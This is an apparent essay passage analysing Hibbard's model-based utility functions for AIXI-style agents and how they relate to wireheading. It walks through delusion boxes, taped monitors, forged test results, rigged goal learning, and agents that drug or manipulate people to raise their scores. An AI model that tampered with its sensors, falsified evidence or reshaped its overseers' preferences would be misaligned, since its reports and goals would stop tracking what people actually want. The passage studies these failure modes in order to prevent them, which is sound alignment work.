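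More evidence usually reduces this problem. Statisticians call a very similar rule minimum description length, because the most probable program is the one that gives the shortest combined description of the model and the data. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, proved that its predictions converge to the true probabilities if the true model is among the candidates. But the rule can make far more errors before then than the full mixture of models. If the true model has prior weight w, the mixture's total squared error is at most ln(1/w). *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* gives a bound for the single best model that grows with 1/w instead. For w = 2^−20, ln(1/w) is about 14, while 1/w is about a million. Poland and Hutter show that the larger bound cannot be improved in general, even for models of biased coins, although the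 two methods perform similarly under some additional assumptions. These results concern predicting a given sequence, but an agent also influences which evidence it sees and may never collect the observations that would correct it.

In the book, Hibbard finds that λ(h) may not be the true program, however long the history. The probability that a particular wrong program ranks above the true one is at most the ratio of their priors, so a wrong program that is 10 bits longer ranks above it in at most 1 in 1,024 histories. The bound does not limit this probability for shorter programs, and an unlucky early run of observations can mislead the agent permanently. However, Hibbard shows that for the large class of programs that cannot get trapped in separate groups of states, the chosen program will come to behave very much like the true one.

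Similar behaviour is enough for prediction, but it may not be enough to define utility. Suppose the robot cannot tell the two dogs' barks apart. A program that tracks only how many dogs are settled may then predict every sound as well as one that tracks each dog, and it may be shorter. If so, the agent will prefer the shorter program, however long it listens. But if the designers' specification concerns one particular dog, nothing in the chosen model corresponds to that dog.

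The alternative is to keep all the models and compute utility within each. *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (Mennen, 2012) proposes this for AIXI. AIXI's programs are deterministic, so a program q and the agent's actions together determine everything that happens. Mennen defines utility as U(q, actions) and sums it over all programs that fit the history, using AIXI's usual weights. The agent would then check the garden gate. But U has to identify the dogs in every program, however strangely the program represents them, while Hibbard's matching procedure has to search only one program. Hibbard's book also gives a formula that predicts with a mixture of all finite loop programs. A computer cannot complete this infinite sum but can approximate it as closely as required.

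Keeping every model does not guarantee good behaviour either. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a badly chosen prior can prevent AIXI from ever converging to optimal actions.

### General utility functions for AIXI

Researchers had proposed several replacements for AIXI's reward by 2014, but *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) appears to be the first rigorous treatment of general utility functions. It assigns a utility to each complete history, which may be infinite, and lists Hibbard's proposal among those its framework covers.

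They prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, meaning that the utilities of two histories must converge as the histories agree for longer. Without this condition there may be no best policy. For example, if an agent can claim a single prize worth 1 − 1/t at step t, waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. Mennen had found the same problem and proposed a similar condition. Hibbard's agents satisfy the continuity condition because they discount the future. With utilities between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ < 1, two histories that agree for the first n steps can differ in total value by at most γ^n/(1 − γ), which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

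AIXI's unlimited programs cause a harder problem. Some of them produce a few observations and then run forever without producing another, and AIXI cannot screen them out. As a result, the probabilities of the next observation can add up to less than 1. Suppose AIXI gives 0.6 to an observation with utility 1 and 0.3 to the only other possible observation, with utility 0.5. There are at least two ways to interpret the missing 0.1:

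- It is the probability that the agent dies. The designers then have to assign a utility to a history that stops there. If they choose 0, the expected utility is 0.75.
- It reflects ignorance about what comes next. A pessimistic agent assigns the missing probability to the worse observation, which gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

Wyeth and Hutter develop the second interpretation using the Choquet integral, which calculates expected values when probabilities are incomplete. Here it gives the lowest expected utility among all the ways of filling in the missing probabilities. If rewards are never negative and can be 0, this reproduces AIXI's standard values.

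In other cases the interpretation can change what the agent does. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a 50% chance that the interaction ends first. The reward at step t has weight 2^−t. If the ending is interpreted as death, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3. If it is interpreted as ignorance, the pessimistic agent assumes that it would then receive the lowest possible reward, which is 1. Always choosing action 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent prefers action 2 even though it may die. Wyeth and Hutter do not claim that ignorance justifies pessimism, and they leave open how missing probability should be treated.

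The second interpretation has a computational advantage. Under suitable conditions, a program can approximate the agent's expected utility from below with increasing accuracy, although there may be no way to tell how close the approximation is. This is not always possible if missing probability is interpreted as death, for example when rewards can be negative. Hibbard's finite loop programs avoid the issue because they always produce a next observation and their probabilities add up to 1.

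The new framework does not specify which utility function designers should choose. They can use it to describe an agent that values pictures of calm dogs as easily as one that values the dogs' state in a learned model. In a post about the paper, *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth doubts that a safe and useful utility function will be easy to write down and says the paper does not address that problem directly.

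## Does valuing the model stop self-delusion?

Hibbard answered this question with two small artificial worlds in which an agent with a model-based utility function can falsify its own observations but chooses not to. Hibbard acknowledges that these examples do not prove anything about a broad class of agents. A more general argument starts from how a rational agent's beliefs respond to evidence, and it also shows when valuing the model fails to prevent self-delusion.

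### Matching a hidden variable

The first world has three variables, s, r and v, each of which is 0 or 1. The agent can see s and v but not r. Three rules update them at every step:

- The new s is 1 if exactly one of the old r and v was 1, and otherwise 0. With probability 0.01, an error flips the result.
- The new r is the old s.
- The new v is the old r.

Without errors, the variables repeat every seven steps. (If all three are ever 0, they stay at 0 until an error occurs.)

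| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s (visible) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| r (hidden) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| v (visible) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent sets four action variables at each step. One, a, is a guess, and the agent's utility is 1 if a matches the variable it cannot observe and 0 otherwise. The other three, b, c and d, form the delusion box. When b is 1, the agent sees the values it chose for c and d instead of s and v, but the environment itself is unaffected.

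The designers' specification mentions only an unobserved variable, so the agent must first learn a model that contains one. During training it could notice that the visible pair cycles through seven steps, although two on/off variables have only four combinations. If it switches the box on for a few steps and then off again, the cycle usually resumes at the right step, so something other than the agent's observations must be storing the position. The world must therefore have at least three variables of its own.

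Hibbard then wrote a short program to check whether a rival model of the same length could produce the same cycle. It tried 1,458 candidates, covering every set of rules with one two-input operation ("and", "or" or "exclusive or") and two simple copies, with both starting values of r. Two reproduced the cycle, and they are the same model with the inputs to "exclusive or" swapped. An unlucky run of errors could still lead the agent to a wrong model, for example if the errors coincided with its guesses. The book argues that the probability of learning the right model approaches 1 as training gets longer.

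Hibbard proves that an agent with the right model will never switch the box on. The proof compares futures in which the agent can see with futures in which it can't. Hibbard's book says the agent will estimate r correctly 99% of the time if it watches and 50% of the time if it blinds itself. The first figure is slightly too low. By the second rule, r always equals the previous value of s, which a watching agent has just seen, so it knows r exactly and scores 1. Its accuracy falls to 0.99 after one blinded step, because it must then infer the missing s from the first rule, which has a 1% chance of error. Its accuracy is about 0.96 after seven blinded steps and about 0.72 after 70, and in the long run it falls to the book's 0.5. The conclusion still holds, because every blinded step reduces the agent's expected score.

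### Predicting a visible variable

In the second world, the agent can see s, the variable it cares about, unless it switches on its delusion box. It earns a utility of 1 whenever its guess at one step matches s at the next. The variables r and v now act as a counter that repeatedly runs from one to four. Every fourth step, a coin toss sets s, which keeps its value until the next toss.

An agent that watches can be certain of s on three steps out of four and has an even chance of guessing it on the other, so it averages 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. If it keeps the box on, it must guess coin tosses it never sees and averages 0.5, so it again prefers to watch.

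The figure of 0.875 assumes that the agent guesses after seeing the current value of s. In Hibbard's framework, an agent normally acts before it receives that step's observation, so it would be predicting the value of s two steps after the last one it saw. The score would then be 0.75, which is still better than 0.5.

This example supports a weaker conclusion than the first. In Hibbard's comparison, the agent prefers watching to leaving the box on permanently. But it needs to watch only on the step when the coin lands, which is one step in four. If it knows where it is in the count, it can falsify the next three observations without losing anything.

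### Delusion costs information

Hibbard generalises from the first proof that the agent has to keep observing the environment, because maximising utility requires it to sharpen its probabilities for the hidden states. This does not contradict Ring and Orseau, because their agents computed utility from observations alone.

Hibbard notes an exception for deterministic environments. Once the agent has learned such an environment accurately, further observations give it no new information, so its utility function assigns them no extra value. The book's answer is that our universe is fundamentally random and no agent will ever predict it perfectly. But randomness somewhere in the universe does not make every observation useful, as the three idle steps in the second example show. The agent is indifferent to observing on those steps, so it will switch the camera off if running it uses even a little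 power that the agent wants for something else.

The explanation also depends on the kind of utility function. Both examples reward the agent for accurate guesses, so sharper probabilities raise its score directly. Most goals people would give a machine don't reward accuracy itself. A robot that minds two dogs gets the same expected utility from being 60% sure they are settled as from a 60% chance of finding out for certain that they are. Knowing more helps only if the robot would act on it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* makes the related criticism that Hibbard showed model-based utility solving the delusion-box problem only in specific cases.

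### Why faked evidence cannot raise expected utility

Suppose an agent looks after a patient. Its utility is 1 if the patient is healthy and 0 if not. It believes the patient is healthy with probability 0.6, so its expected utility is 0.6. A bedside monitor shows green for 90% of healthy patients and 20% of ill ones, and red otherwise.

Before looking, the agent expects green with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. Seeing green would raise its belief that the patient is healthy to 0.54/0.62, or about 0.87, while seeing red would lower it to 0.06/0.38, or about 0.16. The average of these two beliefs, weighted by the probability of each colour, is 0.54 + 0.06 = 0.6, the same as its present belief.

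Now suppose the agent can tape a green light over the monitor. Its model includes the tape, so it knows that it will see green whether the patient is healthy or ill. Seeing green is therefore no longer evidence that the patient is healthy, and the agent's belief stays at 0.6.

The same holds for any action a, observation o and internal state history z:

sum over o of ρ(o | ha) · P(z | hao) = sum over o of P(o, z | ha) = P(z | ha)

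The left side is the average of the agent's possible later beliefs about z. The right side is its belief after it chooses the action but before it sees the result. Model-based utility is an average over z, so if the utility depends only on z and the agent's actions, the same equality holds for expected utility. An action can raise the right side by improving the patient's actual prospects, as a good treatment would, but not by changing only which observation arrives.

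The essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* derives the two-outcome version of this rule and points out that any expectation of evidence in one direction must be balanced by an expectation of evidence in the other. Probability theorists call a quantity with this property a martingale. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) uses this property to test agents built on language models. A rational agent's current belief should not predict the direction of its next change. If strong beliefs tend to grow stronger, the agent is becoming entrenched, and if they tend to weaken, it is over-reacting to evidence.

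By this argument, the agent has no incentive to falsify its observations in either deterministic or random worlds, and its utility function does not need to reward guessing. Hibbard's point about information implies that falsifying also lowers the agent's expected utility whenever it has a decision to make. Suppose that an operation would leave any patient, healthy or ill, with a 0.7 chance of being healthy afterwards, and that without it the patient stays as they are. If the monitor is covered, the agent does best to operate, with an expected utility of 0.7. If the monitor works, the agent can operate on red and leave the patient alone on green, for an expected utility of 0.38 × 0.7 + 0.54 = 0.806. Covering the monitor would therefore lower its expected utility by about 0.11.

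### When the tampering drops out of the calculation

The equality holds only if the agent uses the same model to predict its observations and to interpret them. If that model omits the tape's effect, the agent may delude itself by accident, because it will take the green light as good news. But it will not tape the monitor to get a green light, since it doesn't expect the tape to produce one.

An agent has a motive to tape the monitor when its planner accounts for the tape but its health estimate does not. For example, the planner may correctly predict that the monitor will show green after taping, while a separate procedure estimates the patient's health from the colour alone. The planner can predict that this procedure will report 0.87, so if it chooses actions by the resulting health estimate, it will tape the monitor. This is a practical reason to make utility depend on actions as well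 as observations, as Hibbard insists. In both of his artificial worlds, the agent also had a training period to learn exactly what the box did.

The equality can also fail if beliefs change for reasons other than evidence. Under the philosophical principle of "reflection", a rational agent's present probabilities are a weighted average of its future ones. *Superconditioning* (2024) reports wide agreement that this is not a general requirement of rationality, since in many of the problem cases a belief shifts without new evidence. An agent that could erase its memory of applying the tape would be such a case. Hibbard's equations exclude this case because they give the agent a complete record of its history.

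### Choosing the model again

A more serious difficulty comes from Hibbard's learning rule, under which the agent keeps only the most probable model and chooses again as evidence comes in. Suppose the agent has two models of the patient's disease. Model A has probability 0.6 and implies that the patient is healthy with probability 0.6. Model B has probability 0.4 and implies that the patient is healthy with probability 0.9. The agent uses A and values the situation at 0.6.

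A laboratory test would help the agent decide between the models but reveal nothing else about this patient. It comes back positive with probability 0.3 if A is right and 0.8 if B is right. A positive result would raise the probability of B to 0.32/0.5, or 64%, so the agent would switch models and its estimate of the patient's health would rise to 0.9. A negative result would leave the estimate at 0.6.

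If the agent scores each imagined future with the model it would hold in that future, the test looks valuable in itself. Under A's predictions, the agent's expected utility after the test is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.69, although the test does nothing for the patient. Forging a positive result would raise this to 0.9 if the procedure that selects the model accepted the forgery as genuine. An agent that averaged over both models would have no such incentive to run the test, because its expected value for the patient's condition would be 0.72 both before and after.

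The two-argument utility function in Hibbard's book avoids this problem in planning because it evaluates every imagined future using the model learned from the actual history. In the example, a forged test is worth 0.6, the same as no test. Hibbard compares this to refusing an addictive drug. A person thinking about taking methamphetamine predicts that they would neglect their health and family, and judges that future by what matters to them now.

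But the protection covers only the agent's motives when it plans. If a misleading result enters the actual history for some other reason, the agent may switch to model B and judge everything by it. An agent that foresees such a switch may also try to prevent it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* shows why with a simple case. One model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), while its successor represents it as (0.1, 0.9). A utility function that uses those numbers without adjustment would reverse the agent's preferences when the model changed, even if the world stayed the same.

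*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* compares two designs. An agent that expects its later actions to follow from its later model may have reason to preserve the model it has now. An agent that plans as though its present model will also choose its future actions has no reason to influence the later model at all. The second result assumes that the utility function is fixed and that the environment cannot read the model directly. (Whether an agent would protect its utility function from change is a separate question, covered later.)

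### A theorem about inner states

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, generalized Hibbard's argument. They consider a simplified agent that takes one action and receives one reward. The state of the world consists of an inner state, such as the position on a chessboard, and a delusion function, which describes what the agent's sensors do to the reward. An undamaged sensor passes the reward on unchanged, but one that the agent has reprogrammed might report a reward of 1 whatever happens on the board.

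Their theorem says that if utility depends only on the inner state, the value of an action a is

V(a) = sum over inner states of B(inner state | a) · u(inner state)

where B is the agent's probability that the action leads to that state. The proof takes one line. For each inner state, utility is the same under every delusion function, so the probabilities of the different delusions simply add together and disappear from the calculation. Two actions that leave the patient equally likely to be healthy therefore have the same value, whatever they do to the monitor. There is also an approximate version. If tampering can change the utility of a state by at most ε, each action's value differs by at most ε from what the formula gives with undamaged sensors.

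Hibbard told Everitt and Hutter privately that model-based utility functions were "different in spirit" from utilities over inner states, but they thought a similar argument seemed to apply to both. Everitt and Hutter start with a set of states and a utility function already defined on them, while Hibbard's agent has to learn its states and then match a specification to them. Hibbard's functions can also refer to the agent's actions, as the guess in each of his examples does. The theorem therefore supports his conclusion for an agent that has finished learning its states and matching the specification to them. Everitt and Hutter expect that writing the utility function by hand may be very hard when designers can't read the agent's internal representation, as with a neural network.

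Everitt and Hutter also show that a utility function over states can assign high utility to delusion. An agent's sensors are part of the world, so a full description of the state includes their condition. They define a utility equal to the reward *after* the delusion function has acted on it. This utility is a function of the state, and it is highest when the sensor is stuck at 1. Similarly, an agent could have an accurate model of the patient, the monitor and the tape, and value "the monitor shows green". It would still tape the monitor, even though its utility came entirely from its learned model. Hibbard's remedy therefore works only if the utility function refers to the right part of the model, which is the binding problem discussed later.

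### Steering the evidence about a goal

The agent discussed so far knows its utility function. Instead of a reward-driven agent, Dewey proposed one that starts out uncertain about the right utility function and learns it from evidence. Such an agent can cheat in another way, by arranging the evidence so that it learns a goal that is easy to achieve.

Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a chess-playing agent that learns its goal from rewards. It considers two utility functions:

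| Utility function | Neutral position | Agent loses | Agent's belief that it is the true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 0 | −1 | 2/3 |
| u2 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

Under the agent's current beliefs, losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so it should prefer the neutral position. But suppose it loses on purpose and sets its sensor to report a reward of 1. The agent treats this fake reward as genuine. Since a loss would have brought −1 under u1, it concludes that u2 must be its true goal and values the loss at 1. It has falsified the evidence about what it should want. The theorem about inner states does not prevent this, because both utility functions depend only on the inner state.

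The mistake has the same structure as the one with the taped monitor. When the agent predicts its reward, it takes the altered sensor into account. When it uses the reward to learn its goal, it does not. Everitt and Hutter turn this mismatch into a test. They let the agent take an action only if, in every state the action might lead to, two sets of probabilities agree:

B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r

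B(r | s) is the probability that the agent will receive reward r in state s. C(r | s) is the probability that the true utility of s is r, according to the agent's beliefs about its goal. After an honest loss, both distributions assign probability 2/3 to −1 and 1/3 to 1. After the faked loss, B assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1, while C still assigns probability 1/3 to a utility of 1, so the agent is not allowed to take that action.

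Under this restriction, the agent's expected later belief about each utility function equals its present belief. Everitt and Hutter prove that the agent then values actions only by their effect on the state, weighted by its current beliefs about the goal. The agent can still learn. In their analogy, deciding to look in the fridge should not change your belief about whether there is milk, but seeing milk should. The designers need only be able to query the agent's probabilities. They do not have to list the ways of tampering with a sensor or find the sensor's condition inside the agent's representation.

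The restriction still allows some falsification. In the neutral position both utility functions predict a reward of 0, so the agent may choose a sensor that is stuck at 0, though it gains nothing by doing so. Everitt and Hutter say that the stuck sensor is also allowed when the agent loses, but that conflicts with their definition, since both utility functions then predict a reward other than 0.

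A small simulation tested the restriction in 20 states, each combining one of five inner states with one of four sensor conditions. An ordinary reward-maximising agent always chose a state in which the sensor reported the maximum reward of 3. The restricted agent first used two states where the sensor was known to be accurate to form its beliefs about ten possible utility functions. Under most settings, the restriction left it only actions that kept the sensor intact.

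The method has two strong requirements: B and C must agree exactly whenever the sensor is accurate, and at least one permitted action must exist. The theorem covers only a single step. Everitt and Hutter left open whether it extends to agents that act repeatedly, and how much B and C can disagree before it fails.

### When a preserved average is not enough

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied longer sequences of actions. They call a learning process "riggable" if the agent's actions can change the reward function it expects to learn. Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer. The reward is 10 for becoming a banker and 1 for becoming a doctor. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor", it can choose its own goal by choosing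 whom to ask. An agent with a riggable learning process may even choose actions that are certain to lower its reward under every goal it is considering.

If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, each parent has an even chance of saying "banker", so the child can't improve its prospects by choosing between them. The expected reward function is then a martingale, like the beliefs about the patient. Even then, an agent may still have reason to change its goal. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it will want the other side to win. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the expected reward function is unchanged. But the agent will choose the swap, because it can then achieve its goal by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

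The pairing of goals with circumstances has changed. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stricter condition, calling a process "uninfluenceable" if the reward function depends only on the environment and the agent just discovers it. Everitt and Hutter's restriction is also stricter than preserving an average over all outcomes, because it must hold in each state an action might lead to. A utility function that designers fix in advance over a fixed model automatically meets Armstrong and colleagues' condition, since the agent has nothing to learn about its goal. The risk returns if the agent learns its goal from people, whose answers it may be able to influence.

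### If the model is wrong

All of these arguments rely on the agent's own beliefs to judge actions, and those beliefs may be false. Hibbard replied that an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer will come to harm long before wireheading matters. This is reasonable for an agent that predicts the world badly, because it will fail at ordinary tasks and its designers will probably notice.

The reply is weaker for a capable agent. An agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer can learn from experience, if it survives, because the pistol does not behave as a hair dryer should. A mistake about what the agent values may never produce such a surprise. Suppose the agent's "patient is healthy" variable tracks whether the patient is quiet. The model may predict every monitor reading correctly, and the agent could pass every test involving pistols and hair dryers, but it would still be willing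 to keep the patient sedated.

Planning also makes such errors more harmful. Suppose ten treatments each give the patient a 0.6 chance of recovery, but the model misjudges some of them by up to 0.1 in either direction. The agent will choose the treatment with the highest estimate, at or near 0.7, so it tends to choose treatments that the model overrates.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* accepts Hibbard's approach as a solution only if the utility function can interpret the agent's beliefs accurately. Otherwise the agent may move into belief states that the function misinterprets. The paper also requires that observations sometimes reveal how the task is going. In its example, a robot that collects diamonds on a grid can tape pictures of diamonds over parts of its camera, but all the pictures come off if it tries to add a fifth. A model trained to predict observations therefore has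 to keep track of the real diamonds while the pictures hide them, since the robot may see them again.

Hibbard's first world has the same feature, because the cycle of seven reappears whenever the agent switches off the box. If a fake were permanent, the real diamonds might never affect another observation. A model trained only to predict what the robot will see could then leave out the diamonds without becoming less accurate.

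## How were human values to enter the utility function?

Hibbard wanted a goal for AI systems powerful enough to affect everyone, and over more than ten years he proposed several ways to derive it from human values. The first used human happiness as the reward.

### Rewarding machines for happiness

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, proposed that simple machines first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness from people's expressions. Engineers would then build the result into more complex machines as fixed emotional values. These machines would also learn to predict future happiness and use the predictions as rewards. Hibbard rejected written laws for robots because laws are ambiguous and a clever enough machine would look for loopholes. Because a machine that maximised average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people, he suggested the model of a mother who values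 each child and gives her attention where it is needed.

Yudkowsky objected in 2003 that a drug, or vast numbers of microscopic mannequins with happy faces, would satisfy such a machine's values. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered that an intelligent mind has a model of the world, in which happiness would mean family life, food, freedom and friends. He loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, he wrote, yet his model never led him to consider replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. But Hibbard rejects the replacement because he values his wife and not only the sound of her voice, not because of his model. He later drew the same distinction with the family dogs.

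Yudkowsky and Hibbard resumed their argument in 2006. Yudkowsky had already warned, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, that an AI trained to make humans smile might tile the solar system with tiny smiley faces. In a draft book chapter, he now asked whether Hibbard's machine would do this to the galaxy. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the scenario contradictory because it supposes an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one. In *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) also complained that Yudkowsky was attacking an old version of the proposal. Since 2004, Hibbard had proposed that machines keep relearning what humans and happiness are, reinforced by agreement from the people they currently recognise.

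Yudkowsky (2006) replied the next day that he saw no relevant difference between the two versions. The machine does not inspect its own code and reject it if the result seems foolish. While it is weak, it cannot make molecular smiley faces, so nobody corrects it for counting them as smiles. Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* presents this as a classification problem. Suppose the training examples are three smiles, marked positive, and frowns, cats, a boat and a car, marked negative. A rule that counts only human smiles fits all of these examples, but so does a rule that also counts molecular smiley faces. A superintelligent machine could easily tell the two kinds of face apart and still assign reward to both.

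The essay then supposes that the machine has learned exactly what Hibbard means by a smile. The machine would behave well as long as pleasing people was its only way to produce smiles, but later it could wire human faces into a permanent smile.

These are separate objections, and Hibbard eventually accepted the second. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) says that the AI would modify people to make them easier to satisfy, and that a new design supersedes the proposals of 2001, 2004 and 2008. He still thought the smiley-face argument was mistaken and now called it moot, which is true only if the new design no longer depends on the boundary of a learned category.

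### Two agents and many surrogates

The new design starts from the claim that people cannot accurately write down their own values. Hibbard cites experiments in which men chose between photographs of two women's faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the one they had rejected. Many of the men readily explained why they had preferred it. Translation programs that learned from large samples of real language did better than those built on linguists' rules, so learning values statistically might also work better than writing them down. But this approach is circular, because learning human values takes a powerful AI, and a powerful AI is safe only if it already knows them.

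In 2012 Hibbard tried to break the circle by dividing the work between two agents:

1. The first agent, π_model, only learns. It watches people, their conversations and their physical surroundings for a period that its designers choose. It then computes the most probable program, λ(h_m), for the history h_m it has seen, and reports that program.
2. The second agent, π_act, acts in the world. It uses the reported model both to predict what its actions will do and to work out how people would value the results.

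The first agent must model how the world responds to an AI's actions, so it needs a history that includes such actions, but it is unsafe to let this agent act. Many surrogate agents therefore act in its place. Each surrogate communicates with one person, in words and pictures, and never with another surrogate.

Hibbard keeps the surrogates separate to avoid a danger he illustrates with an imagined company, Omniscience. Its central AI runs everyone's electronic companion, so it learns who influences whom and how ideas spread. If it were told to maximise profits, it could steer the whole of society. Hibbard argues that a surrogate that knows only one person cannot develop such a model of society. The first agent does develop one but has no means of using it.

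### Would the first agent misreport?

Hibbard offers a proof that π_model will report its model accurately and take no unintended actions. The agent maximises only P(h_m | q) · ρ(q), which depends on a candidate program q and a history that is already over. Suppose program A scores three times as high as program B, but people would respond to a report of B by giving the agent more computing power. The agent would still report A, because reporting B would not change either score. It also makes no predictions, so it never works out how people would respond.

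This is correct for the agent as Hibbard defines it. But "accurately" means only that the agent reports the program its search has found, which may be wrong about the world. The proof also assumes an exact search. Engineers would have to use an approximate method, and they might keep whichever one scored best over many rounds of reports. If the reports influenced people, this selection could favour methods whose reports made people easier to predict, even though no single search had selected for that effect. Hibbard's proof does not cover this case because it considers one report on one fixed history.

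The surrogates are a larger gap, because they do act. The 2012 paper describes them as safe and of human-level intelligence, but this is an assumption that the proof does not cover. A surrogate could learn a lot about society from one talkative person. If all the surrogates share a design, they could also push millions of people in the same direction without communicating with each other.

The surrogates' conversations with people might change the values that the first agent is trying to learn. Two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that sharing emotions with an AI made people significantly more likely to choose an AI over a human for such conversations in future. The participants chose immediately after the conversation, so the effect may have been brief, but surrogates would presumably talk to people for much longer.

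The surrogates also cover too few kinds of action. They mostly talk, whereas π_act might build dams or reorganise hospitals. The first agent can learn about dams by watching people build them, but its history contains no example of how people react when an AI builds one.

### Asking modelled people for scores

The designers draw up a list, D, of the people whose values count. The learned model should contain a working model of each of them. π_act can converse with these modelled people in ordinary language, as the surrogates did with the real people, and asks each of them to score a possible future from 0 to 1.

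The model is partly random, so the same person may give different answers. The agent takes an average over all conversations that end with a score within a time limit:

score = sum over z″ of P(z″) · w(z″) / sum over z″ of P(z″)

Here z″ is one way the conversation could go, P(z″) is its probability and w(z″) is the score it ends with. If a modelled person named Ana answers 0.7 with probability 0.6, answers 0.9 with probability 0.3 and otherwise fails to answer, her score is (0.42 + 0.27)/0.9, or about 0.77. For young children, the agent asks the models of their parents or guardians.

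Hibbard stresses that Ana judges one situation at a time, including many she would never have thought of, rather than describing her values. The designers also don't have to understand how the model's internal states produce her answers, which matters because nobody knows how to read a person's values directly out of such a model.

A real person could never answer so many questions. With ten possible actions and ten possible observations at each step, there are 10^20 ten-step histories. Hibbard concedes that no computer in this universe could evaluate the equations exactly. He suggests sampling some of the histories and dividing the model into modules, perhaps one for conversation with each person. In the 2015 interview with MIRI, he said that the utility function alone would be very complex to compute.

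### Corrupting the reward generator

In the simplest version of the design, the agent imagines a future and asks the people in it how they value their recent experience. Those people are part of the environment, so the agent can change them to make them give higher scores. Hibbard regards this corruption of the reward generator as another form of wireheading.

Suppose D contains only Ana and Ben. The agent can open a clinic in their village or put a drug in the water that makes people content with whatever they have. Only the drug would change their tastes.

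| Future | Ana's score today | Ben's score today | Ana's score in that future | Ben's score in that future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Drug | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

If the people in each future judge that future, the drug scores higher, with an average of 0.95 against 0.70 for the clinic. If Ana and Ben judge both futures as they are today, the clinic scores higher, with 0.70 against 0.15. The agent has not deceived itself in either case, because its model correctly predicts that a drugged Ana would give a score of 1. Defining utility over the model instead of the observations therefore does not protect against this kind of corruption.

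Hibbard's remedy is a utility function with three arguments, u(h_m, h_x, h′):

- h_m is the actual history from which the agent learned its model.
- h_x is the history that determines whose values count, and at what time.
- h′ is the possible future under judgement.

Setting h_x equal to h′ would let the drugged Ana and Ben judge their own future. Hibbard instead sets h_x equal to h_m, so the agent maximises u(h_m, h_m, h′) and today's people judge every future. The agent cannot change these scores by anything it does to them later.

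Today's Ana cannot report her experience of a future she has not lived through, so the agent has to show it to her. It runs two copies of the model. One has reached the end of the possible future, and the other contains Ana as she is now. The agent sends sights and sounds from the first copy to Ana in the second. She chooses what to look at over a short period at the end of that future, and continues until she gives a score. In the drugged village, she might see her future self smiling despite an untreated wound.

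*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the same choice of judges without using Hibbard's framework. In one example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates further exposure at +100. If Bob's self at the time scores each step, three steps of exposure total +100, and the best policy over any period longer than two steps is to convert him. If Bob's initial self scores every step, the best policy is to leave him alone.

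The initial self is not always a safe judge either. In another of their examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will dislike the life once he has it. An assistant that follows his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although by then he rates every step at −10. Hibbard's function could do the same. It removes the agent's motive to change people to get better scores, but the agent may still change them in pursuit of something today's people want. Today's Derek might prefer another future if he saw how unhappy he would become, or he might think the poems worth the unhappiness.

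### Combining the scores

The agent needs a single number for each future, so it has to combine everyone's scores. Hibbard first takes the average. He admits that adding up different people's values has no rigorous basis, but argues that an AI that could not combine them would have to serve one person, who would become a dictator. Limiting each score to between 0 and 1 gives everyone the same maximum influence, which he compares to "one person, one vote".

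Averaging also reduces the noise in individual answers. If each person's score is off by about 0.2 at random, the average over 10,000 people is off by about 0.002. Averaging does not reduce errors that everybody shares.

An average may favour people who are already doing well. Hibbard therefore considers the philosopher John Rawls's argument that social and economic inequalities should benefit the least well-off most. The maximin rule applies this idea by judging each future by its lowest score. Hibbard thinks this goes too far, since even the most progressive societies do not help only their least contented members. If nothing could satisfy one person, the agent would also have no way to improve its utility.

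The compromise is to pass each score through a function f before averaging. The function always rises but becomes less steep, so an improvement for someone with a low score counts for more than the same improvement for someone with a high one. Hibbard compares it to progressive taxation. He doesn't choose a particular function, but f(x) = (3x − x²)/2 meets his conditions. Suppose Ana and Ben face three ways of spending public money:

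| Plan | Ana | Ben | Average | Lowest score | Average after applying f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend most on Ana's area | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Share the money | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Equal results at high cost | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.57 |

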